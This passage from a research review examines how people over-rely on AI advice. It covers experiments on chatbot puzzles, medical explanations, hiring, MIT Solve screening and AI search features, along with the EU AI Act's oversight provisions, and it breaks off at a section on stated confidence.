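In the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Those who rated it higher did not follow its classification more closely, so a trust survey would not have identified the physicians most at risk of following wrong advice.

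### Language models and "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

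In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong.

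Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count it as surrender whenever a participant adopted a wrong answer, which would include participants who thought hard and found the explanation convincing.

The 79.8% figure also overstates the harm. People chose when to consult the chatbot, and may have done so mostly when they had no answer. Many would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Across all the puzzles, including those where people didn't consult the chatbot, having access to it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when the chatbot was wrong and raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right. At those rates, access would have improved accuracy overall if the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time.

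Participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire were more likely to follow wrong answers. This differs from the result for physicians, so a trust score may help predict over-reliance in only some settings.

### How many errors does wrong advice add?

We can estimate the harm of wrong advice only by comparing it with no advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five hiring experiments that made this comparison, with 1,403 students and human resources staff. Participants decided whether each of 16 applicants met the criteria for a job, and 75% of the advice given was right. Those who received advice followed it in 37% to 44% of the cases where it was wrong, while those who received none were wrong in 27% to 32%. In the two experiments that compared sources, it made little difference whether the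 advice supposedly came from an AI or a human colleague.

The same comparison is possible for three of the other experiments.

| Task | Share of advice that was wrong | Errors after wrong advice | Errors without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flights, unannounced events | 6% of events | 41% | 3% |
| Breast screening, cancers the AI missed | 35% of cancers | 61% | 29% |
| Puzzles with a chatbot | About 50% | 69% | 54% |
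| Hiring | 25% | 37–44% | 27–32% |

Wrong advice raised error rates by 38 percentage points in the flights and 32 in breast screening, but only 14 in the puzzles and 9 to 12 in hiring. The two largest increases were in omission errors. One possible reason is that nothing prompts people to look again when a tool gives no warning, whereas people solving a puzzle or judging an applicant have a definite question to answer. These four studies cannot establish this because they differ in many other ways.

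### Why people follow wrong advice

People may follow wrong advice to save effort. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each right answer and immediately told them whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. People could evidently tell right answers from wrong ones better than they normally bothered to, although the experiment does not show whether the money or the feedback made the difference.

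Saving effort is sometimes sensible. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described checking less when they were in a hurry, the stakes were low or they were confident in the AI. Some did this deliberately, but others noticed only afterwards that they had checked less. Saving effort also does not fully explain why people follow wrong advice. The medical students accepted more false warnings in simple prescribing scenarios (65.8%) than in complex ones (51.7%), although checking a complex case presumably takes more work.

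People also learn to expect good advice from a system that is usually right, and this expectation is often reasonable. In the earlier hospital example, if the only possible readings are "suspicious" and "clear", a radiologist working alone would disagree with the tool on 275 of every 1,000 X-rays. The tool would be right in 225 of these cases and the radiologist in 50. A radiologist who always deferred to the tool would be right in 82% of the disagreements, but would catch none of the tool's errors. Deferring was not reasonable for Skitka's students, because they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

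A third possibility is diffusion of responsibility, in which people try less hard because they feel that someone or something else is responsible. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). These correlations do not prove that offloading responsibility caused the errors, since people may explain their mistakes this way afterwards.

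In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs did no better than people working alone. The students missed 31% of the unannounced events on average, so if the members of a pair had missed events independently, both would have missed the same one only about 10% of the time. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, which may have been a distraction, though real colleagues also have other work to do.

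### Why a more reliable system can lower the catch rate

People are also less likely to find what they are looking for when it is rare. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that radiologists miss a larger share of disease as it becomes less common. He said that about 0.4% of women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. Even if AI removed half of the women as clearly healthy, only about 0.8% of the rest would have cancer.

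The same should apply to an AI tool's errors. As the tool improves, users see fewer errors and have less reason to expect one, so they may catch a smaller share of them. This is an inference from research on disease, and none of the experiments above tested it by varying how often a system was wrong.

Suppose the hospital's tool improves from 90% to 98% accuracy, and as a result the radiologists catch half as large a share of its errors. New X-ray machines then reduce the tool's accuracy to 80% before the radiologists become more careful again.

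| Per 1,000 X-rays | Original tool | Improved tool | After the new machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong readings accepted | 40 | 14 | 140 |

The improved tool is safer even though the radiologists catch a smaller share of its errors. But the lower catch rate means that more wrong readings will get past them if the tool later becomes less reliable. At the original catch rate, the radiologists would have accepted 80 wrong readings after the change of machines instead of 140.

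### What laboratory studies exaggerate and understate

Laboratory studies exaggerate how often people encounter wrong advice. Researchers plant many errors so that they can measure how people respond. In the experiments on mammography, hiring and puzzles, between 25% and 50% of the advice was wrong. The number of mistakes in these studies is therefore a poor guide to the number in practice. The share of errors that people catch may be closer to the share in practice, or it may be too high, because frequent errors give people more reason to be suspicious.

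Most participants also had little to lose. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people said they checked AI output more carefully when the stakes were high. But people sometimes follow wrong advice even then. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

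Long experiments may provoke over-reliance by boring people. Zhang, Tong and colleagues investigated this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023) by asking 47 participants to identify people's occupations from 50 short biographies, with advice from an AI that was wrong once in every five tasks. Some participants completed all the tasks in one sitting, and others in ten short sessions at least an hour apart.

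Over-reliance generally increased, by about 13 percentage points from the first five tasks to the last five, while people spent less and less time on each task. It fell slightly only in the group that worked in short sessions without explanations of the AI's advice. Short sessions did not clearly reduce over-reliance overall, but participants found ten of them annoying, so they may not have relieved the boredom. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the long series caused the increase or whether people come to trust an AI more over time. If growing trust is the cause, hour-long experiments would understate the over-reliance of people who use the same tool every day for years.

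Screening experiments may also understate omission errors because cancers are more common in them than in ordinary screening. Two-thirds of the cases in the eye-tracking study were cancers, which gave readers far more reason to search carefully. If Wolfe is right that people miss rare targets more often, readers would miss a larger share of cancers in their daily work.

To test the effect of time pressure, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for those without a time limit. But in a combined analysis of the experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and then found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less often than people without a time limit. Hurried staff may therefore reject bad advice about as often as other staff but be less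 likely to find the right answer themselves.

Seeing an AI's answer before working on a question may also affect how often people follow wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyzed people's answers to 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, including 76 that it got wrong. People who saw the AI's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. They improved on the questions the AI got right but made no meaningful gain on those it got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers.

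Researchers also find problems other than over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found that ten described over-reliance or related biases. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing an AI make a mistake. The number of studies reporting each problem depends on what they set out to measure, so it doesn't show which problem is more common.

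### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

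Making people aware of automation bias helps, but the evidence suggests that it does not help enough. In her second experiment, Skitka warned some students about the bias and explained how to avoid it. They still followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these measures reduced omission errors. The power to override a system also does little to prevent omission errors, because the system has given the overseer no warning to reject.

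Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Skitka's pairs performed no better than individuals, but they worked together on one screen. Separate checks could work better, as long as neither person learns the other's answer first.

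## Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

A warning about automation bias tells people to check an AI's output but doesn't help them check it. An explanation might help, because people can compare its reasons with what they already know, and bad reasons could expose a wrong answer. In most of the experiments below, an explanation is a short text that supports the AI's answer but doesn't necessarily describe how the AI arrived at it.

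Early results were discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and people were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence. Cecil and colleagues, whose hiring experiments appear in the previous section, also found that explanations did not reduce the harm of wrong advice.

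### An experiment with medical students

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how explanations change people's beliefs as well as their answers. They recruited 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a large teaching hospital in China. Each student worked through 15 cases drawn at random from a bank of 817 exam questions, making 3,855 decisions in all. Each case described a patient and offered five treatments, one of which was right.

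The students first divided 100 percentage points among the five treatments by how likely they thought each was to be right. They then predicted how much more certain the AI's advice would make them, read the advice, and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded honest and accurate probabilities, and better final answers also increased a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

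The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right on 73.4% of the question bank. The students had averaged 61.7% on a similar test beforehand, so most of them stood to gain from it. They drew cards to decide which of four groups they joined. Two groups saw a single recommendation, and two saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. Within each pair, one group also saw an explanation. One explanation, for a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack, compared his cholesterol and triglyceride results with recommended levels to support choosing a statin over a fibrate.

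Khanna and colleagues defined accuracy as the probability a student finally gave to the right treatment.

| GPT-4o's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Weighting the two effects by how often the advice was right gives 0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9, a net gain of 3.3 points. If the effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 44% of the time. But if each point lost counts three times as much as each point gained, the threshold rises to 70%, just below GPT-4o's actual accuracy of 73.4%.

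Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft of the same paper, gives effects of +4.3 and −4.6 points in its abstract. It appears to be the earlier version, since it still contains an unfilled table reference and its abstract doesn't match its results table, which shows +6.3 and −4.9. Co-author Wei also used the larger figures for an April 2026 talk hosted by BNBU, according to the university's notice, *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2026).

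Explanations drew students toward the AI's answer about equally whether it was right or wrong. When students first favored a wrong treatment and then received right advice, explanations raised their accuracy by 13.9 points, from 74.6% to 88.4% after rounding. When they first favored the right treatment and then received wrong advice, explanations lowered their accuracy by 14.4 points, from 35.7% to 21.3%. Average accuracy rose because the AI was usually right and the students were often wrong.

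Most of the damage came from the wrong advice itself. Students who started out right had given the right treatment a probability of about 80% before seeing the advice. Wrong advice without an explanation lowered this by 44 percentage points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 14.

Khanna and colleagues also compared students by their initial accuracy and certainty. The more accurate but less certain students lost 12.4 points from explanations of wrong advice and gained only 3.6 from explanations of right advice, for a net loss of 0.7. The less accurate but more certain students had a net gain of 9.9. These are exploratory comparisons of fairly small groups, but the pattern makes sense, because people who start with more right answers have more of them to lose.

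From such differences, the researchers conclude that explaining advice only to less accurate users would be worth 43% more than explaining it to everyone. This calculation seems mistaken because it applies the 4.7-point gain of the less accurate half to all users, although the other half would receive no explanations and gain nothing. The average gain would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 from explaining advice to everyone. Selective explanation does better, by 1.4 points to 0.7, if losses count three times as much as gains.

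### Implied accuracy

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate a student would have to believe the AI was for their change of mind to be reasonable. They call this the AI's implied accuracy and derive it from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

Suppose a student gives treatment B a 30% chance, and the AI then recommends B. Let m be the AI's accuracy, and assume that its errors fall evenly on the four wrong treatments. The AI is then 4m/(1 − m) times as likely to recommend B if B is right as it is if some other treatment is right, so the student should multiply the odds on B by that factor. At 73.4% accuracy, the factor is about 11, and the student should move from 30% to 83%. A student who moves to 95% has multiplied the odds by 44, which would be reasonable only if the AI were right about 92% of the time. The implied accuracy is therefore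 92%. (The paper's own example, a move from 30% to 85%, contains a slip. By the formula it implies an accuracy of 77%, not the 85% that the paper gives.)

| GPT-4o's advice | Implied accuracy without explanation | Implied accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

The AI was about 73% accurate throughout. With explanations, students treated it as 15.2 points more accurate than it was when its advice was right, and 6.2 points more accurate when its advice was wrong. But they also overestimated its accuracy without explanations, and explanations added only 3 to 4 points to the overestimate.

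The benchmark of 73% is also somewhat strict. The instructions said only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so a student who assumed 80% made no obvious mistake. A student can also reasonably give a piece of advice more weight than the AI's average accuracy justifies if the explanation contains an argument the student can confirm. But if students were doing this, explanations should have increased implied accuracy mainly for right advice, and the gap between right and wrong advice hardly changed, at 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 with them.

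Explanations also made students more certain. On a scale from 0.2 (all five treatments equally likely) to 1 (complete certainty), their certainty rose from 0.890 to 0.922 when the advice was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. Because it rose more when the advice was wrong, a student's certainty became a slightly worse guide to whether the AI was right.

Khanna and colleagues go further and argue that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong. Their evidence is that explanations increased the change in students' beliefs more when the advice was wrong. This evidence is weaker because students more often agree with right advice from the start, and so have less to change. The nearly equal shifts of 13.9 and 14.4 points suggest that explanations barely affected this ability.

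Implied accuracy can also be lower than true accuracy. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave an AI's predictions too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs, notes that those radiologists saw precise probabilities, while its own participants saw qualitative recommendations. The form of the advice may matter, since the medical students also gave less weight to probabilities than to a single recommendation.

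### Why explanations did more harm when students saw probabilities

Khanna and colleagues found that explanations of wrong advice did more harm when people also saw the AI's probability of being right. They had expected probabilities to limit the harm, because seeing that an AI is only 70% sure should remind people that it may be wrong.

| Form of advice | Right advice, no explanation | Right advice, explanation | Wrong advice, no explanation | Wrong advice, explanation |
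|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two options with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and 3.1 points if they saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a bare probability leaves people unsure what to think, and that an explanation resolves their doubt by giving them a convincing story. Their figures for implied accuracy fit this account. With probabilities, explanations raised the share of wrong advice that students weighted too heavily from 63.5% to 76.2%. With a single recommendation, the share was already 75.8% without explanations and rose only to 77.0% with them.

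However, students who saw both probabilities and explanations still did better when the advice was wrong than students who saw a single recommendation, with or without an explanation. Probabilities helped students somewhat when the advice was wrong, but adding explanations removed much of that benefit. Part of the benefit may have come from the second option, which would sometimes have been the right treatment. Given the standard errors, the difference between 6.6 and 3.1 points could also easily be due to chance.

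Students shown a single recommendation with an explanation had the highest overall accuracy, at 72.1%, but did worst when the advice was wrong. Those shown probabilities without explanations did best when the advice was wrong, although their overall accuracy was the lowest, at 67.7%. A hospital that chose a display by average accuracy would therefore choose the one that led to the most errors when the AI was wrong.

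### When a convincing explanation is not evidence

An explanation helps people judge an answer only if they find explanations of right answers convincing more often than explanations of wrong ones. Suppose the hospital's X-ray tool, which is right 90% of the time, adds a paragraph of reasons to each reading. If radiologists find the paragraph convincing for 90% of right readings but only 45% of wrong ones, a convincing paragraph raises the chance that the reading is right to 95%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 62%. The radiologists then know which readings to examine again. But if they find the paragraph convincing for 90% of both right and wrong readings, the chance stays at 90% whether or not the paragraph convinces them.

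Khanna and colleagues assume that language models are in the second position, because a model can produce equally fluent reasons for a right answer and a wrong one. They did not measure how persuasive their explanations were. They suggest that people would be misled because an explanation from another person often is evidence that an answer is right. They cite Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), who found that explanations between people favor the spread of accurate information, partly because people give richer explanations for right answers.

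In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 US adults to answer eight factual questions each. Each question had two possible answers, and participants had help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

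This supports the assumption, although the experiment made wrong answers unusually plausible. Kim and colleagues selected questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, and prompted GPT-4o to argue for each answer. On easier questions, people might find explanations for wrong answers less convincing.

Explanations from newer models may be more or less helpful overall. GPT-4o is well behind the leading models of late 2026, and explanations help more on average when a model is right more often. But a better model's explanations may also make its remaining wrong answers more convincing.

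### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues also measured how often people accepted Theta's right and wrong answers. The last column of the table is calculated from their results, assuming that people would accept each kind of answer at the same rate as in the experiment if Theta were right 90% of the time.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy, Theta right 50% of the time | Participants' accuracy, Theta right 90% of the time |
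|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. The difference between these increases was not significant. Sources increased acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

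Even so, the best choice for average accuracy depends on how often Theta is right. Sources alone did best in the experiment, where half of Theta's answers were wrong. If Theta were right more than about 75% of the time, explanations alone would do better than sources alone, and at 90%, explanations and sources together would do best. People would still accept more wrong answers with both than with sources alone.

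Sources reduced over-reliance, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. More careful people may have opened more sources, so opening them may not account for the whole difference. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users of AI search cannot assume.

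Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For one question, Theta generated the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, which appeared on only three questions, so other features of those questions could have contributed to the difference.

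Still, about 70% acceptance is high for an explanation that refutes its own answer. Participants could have caught the Brazil error by dividing one number by another, without outside knowledge, so making an error visible evidently does not ensure that people look for it.

### Written rationales for screening proposals

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied explanations in an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose and has to screen thousands of applications. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 of the evaluators were experts and the AI was GPT-4. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation to accept or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a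 written rationale.

Lane and colleagues found that evaluators who saw AI recommendations were 19% more likely to decide in line with them, especially when rejecting proposals. Rationales increased compliance further, but evaluators who saw them made no better decisions than those who saw only recommendations. The study also found signs that rationales led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

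It is less clear whether evaluators with rationales did better than those without any AI. In the 2025 paper, both AI groups did better. But *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions and rationales did not. In both versions, rationales made people follow the AI more but decide no better than with the bare recommendation.

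The newer version attributes this to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification", which made evaluators less likely to override the AI when it was wrong. The AI counted as wrong when it disagreed with an independent panel of experts. That standard is reasonable, but the panel could misjudge an unusual idea.

The experiment gives MIT Solve reason to doubt that rationales add anything to the AI's recommendations, but not reason to give up the AI. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that its tool halved screening time while maintaining the quality of evaluation, and that AI assistance helped novice reviewers most.

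*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked participants' eyes as they reviewed an AI's advice on a shift plan, with and without explanations. When given explanations, they looked more at those and less at the plan itself. They generally welcomed the explanations, and four participants linked them to being more willing to act on the advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice participants accepted or how confident they were. Explanations may therefore reduce checking even when acceptance stays the same.

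### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers argued that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. They varied how hard the mazes were, how hard the explanations were to follow and the payment for right answers, and all three affected over-reliance. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze.

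Suppose a problem takes five minutes to solve, a wrong answer wastes 15 minutes, and the AI is right 90% of the time. Accepting every answer wastes an average of 1.5 minutes per problem, which is less than the five minutes it takes to solve each one yourself. Catching an error saves ten minutes, after subtracting the five needed to find the right answer. Since one answer in ten is wrong, a check that always detects errors is worth doing if it takes less than a minute. People will therefore use an explanation they can check in 20 seconds but ignore one that takes three minutes.

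If the AI improves to 98% accuracy, checking is worth only 12 seconds of a person's time, so people have reason to skip even the 20-second check. This is another way a more reliable system could lower the catch rate.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) extends the argument. It argues that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer, and that this is difficult in most tasks. This would explain much of the conflict between the maze studies and the medical experiment. If an explanation shows a route through a maze, anyone can see whether the route crosses a wall. A medical student can confirm that an explanation quotes a patient's cholesterol correctly, but deciding whether a statin is the right choice takes the same knowledge as answering the question, so checking the explanation saves little effort.

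The 2025 and 2026 experiments described here did not vary the effort of checking on its own, but some of their results fit the theory. In Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier version of the screening study, evaluators judging subjective criteria followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with rationales. Rationales made no difference on objective criteria, which are presumably easier to check against the proposal.

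A study of skin conditions by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had similar results. Explanations from a language model increased automation bias among lay users, who did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Experienced primary care physicians resisted this effect. A physician can check an explanation's description of a skin condition against the image, but a lay user may not know what to look for. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

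The order mattered even for the physicians. Both groups did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Judging first may give people something to check the explanation against, although Khanna's students also judged first and explanations still swayed them.

Knowledge does not always protect people either, since the medical students harmed most by explanations of wrong advice were among the more accurate. They had only text and test results to check, and less experience than the physicians. For beginners, explanations may have no benefit to offset the harm. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly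 improve it compared with no explanation.

### When to expect better discrimination

An explanation is likely to help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it looks different when the answer is wrong, and if they can spot the difference with less effort than the task itself would take. They also need a reason to make that effort. The maze studies met these conditions, as did the sources in Kim's study for the participants who opened them. If people lack the knowledge to check an explanation, or it sounds equally good whether the answer is right or wrong, it will probably just make them accept more answers. This can still improve average accuracy, as it did for the medical students, provided the AI is right often enough and its errors don't do too much harm.

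The conditions can differ even between two outputs of the same tool. When the hospital's tool marks an X-ray as suspicious, it can outline the shadow that prompted the reading. A radiologist can examine that spot in seconds and reject the reading if the shadow is a rib. When the tool marks an X-ray as clear, it has nothing to outline. It can add a paragraph describing normal lungs, but the radiologist can confirm it only by searching the whole image, which is the original task. Explanations are therefore better suited to preventing commission errors than omission errors. In the experiments on flights and breast screening, wrong advice increased omission errors most.

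## Which interface features raise trust regardless of accuracy?

An explanation at least gives users something to check. Other interface features, such as a link or a rating from other users, can change how much people trust an answer even when the answer stays the same. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on AI search that kept the text constant and varied the features around it.

### Labels, links and ratings in AI search

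Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They preregistered the experiment and ran it in spring 2024. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the average was their trust score. They also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

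Each participant joined one of six groups at random. One group saw plain AI answers. Another saw the same text laid out as an ordinary Google result, and the researchers told them that AI had not written it. The other four groups each saw AI answers with a different addition: reference links, colored highlighting, the share of users who had supposedly found such answers helpful, or a short introduction beforehand to how AI search works.

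| Comparison | Trust (points out of 7) | Willingness to share (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result instead of AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Reference links instead of none | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One invalid link instead of all valid links | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Highlighting instead of none | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Highlighting of doubtful claims only, instead of both doubtful and supported claims | −0.34 | −0.49 |
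| Disapproval by other users instead of approval | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Introduction to AI search instead of none | −0.01 | +0.01 |

People trusted the text slightly less when it was presented as an AI answer than as an ordinary search result, and they were less willing to share it. Only the difference in sharing is convincing, because a trust gap this large appeared 27% of the time when Li and Aral randomly reshuffled participants among the groups. The two groups also saw different layouts, so the AI label may not explain the whole difference in sharing.

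Reference links increased both trust and willingness to share, though by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Replacing one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one made no significant difference. Given the margin of error, the bad link could have canceled roughly half the gain in trust, but probably not all of it. Participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each page but showed no sign of noticing the bad ones. They could have noticed a bad link only by opening it, so the result mainly shows that few people check the links.

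One error came from Google's AI rather than the researchers. Asked about government policies to fight inflation, the AI included tax cuts and higher spending, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Links significantly increased trust in this answer too. Kim and colleagues found that sources can help people reject wrong answers, but the sources in their study were relevant and mostly accurate.

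In ordinary use, people often see only a mention of a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots. Of the chatbot responses that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Invoking an authority did not seem to make users less critical. They asked for evidence or disputed the answer somewhat more often when the chatbot did so, perhaps because chatbots cite authorities more on contested questions.

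### What the highlighting and ratings show

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but their figures support a narrower conclusion because no group saw only high-confidence highlighting. Some answers highlighted supported claims in green and doubtful ones in orange, and others highlighted only the doubtful claims. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the figures in the table imply that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points, while the two colors together left it almost unchanged.

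The researchers used green for claims with valid references and orange for claims where they had found conflicting evidence online, so the colors did not represent the AI's own confidence. A reader who trusted an answer less after seeing orange was probably responding sensibly.

Ratings from other users are a clearer case of a feature that changes trust regardless of accuracy, because the researchers generated them at random. Participants saw either a high rating, with 65% to 95% of users finding such answers helpful, or a low one, with 5% to 35%. If we again assume that the two versions were equally common, high ratings raised trust by about 0.12 points compared with no rating, and low ratings lowered it by about 0.09. A company could therefore raise trust in any answer by displaying only favorable ratings.

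Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, but participants never had to make a decision that could turn out right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how many more errors people would accept because of a link or a rating. The effect of the AI label may also have shrunk since early 2024, because AI search is now much more familiar and frequent users trusted it more.

### Fluent wording and human-like personas

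The skin-condition experiments from the previous section did measure decisions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a paragraph of reasons from a language model.

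Fluent text made people more likely to accept the AI's output, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, the bare prediction raised people's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and the paragraph raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, the bare prediction lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points, and the paragraph lowered it by 21.1. The paragraph still improved average accuracy by about 3 points more than the bare prediction did, because the AI was usually right.

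Either the reasons in the paragraphs or their fluent wording could have persuaded people, but one result points to the wording. When the AI was right, the paragraphs persuaded people more than heatmaps or similar images did, and this advantage was clearest among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead researcher Orson Xu warned that "the fluency of the answer can hide the uncertainty underneath it".

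Wrong advice barely changed the accuracy of the 153 primary care physicians who did a harder version of the task. This is weaker evidence that they resisted the advice than it seems, because their first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5% of the time, which left little room for accuracy to fall. Better evidence of their resistance is that medical students relied on the AI more than they did on the same task.

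Tone probably matters as well. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which confident phrasing raised trust even in wrong answers, and hedged phrasing lowered it. Tactful wording can also hide a correction. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a language model's response to it. Most of the ways the models disagreed with false statements did not reliably show readers that the statements were false.

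There is less evidence about human-like personas. The study described earlier linked feeling related to an AI with both higher accuracy and more over-reliance, but it cannot show whether a friendly persona would cause either. People may treat an AI as a colleague even without a persona. In a diagnosis trial described below, some clinicians thanked the AI and praised its ideas. But in the hiring experiments described earlier, it made little difference whether advice supposedly came from an AI or a human colleague, so seeming human may have little effect by itself.

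### Stated confidence

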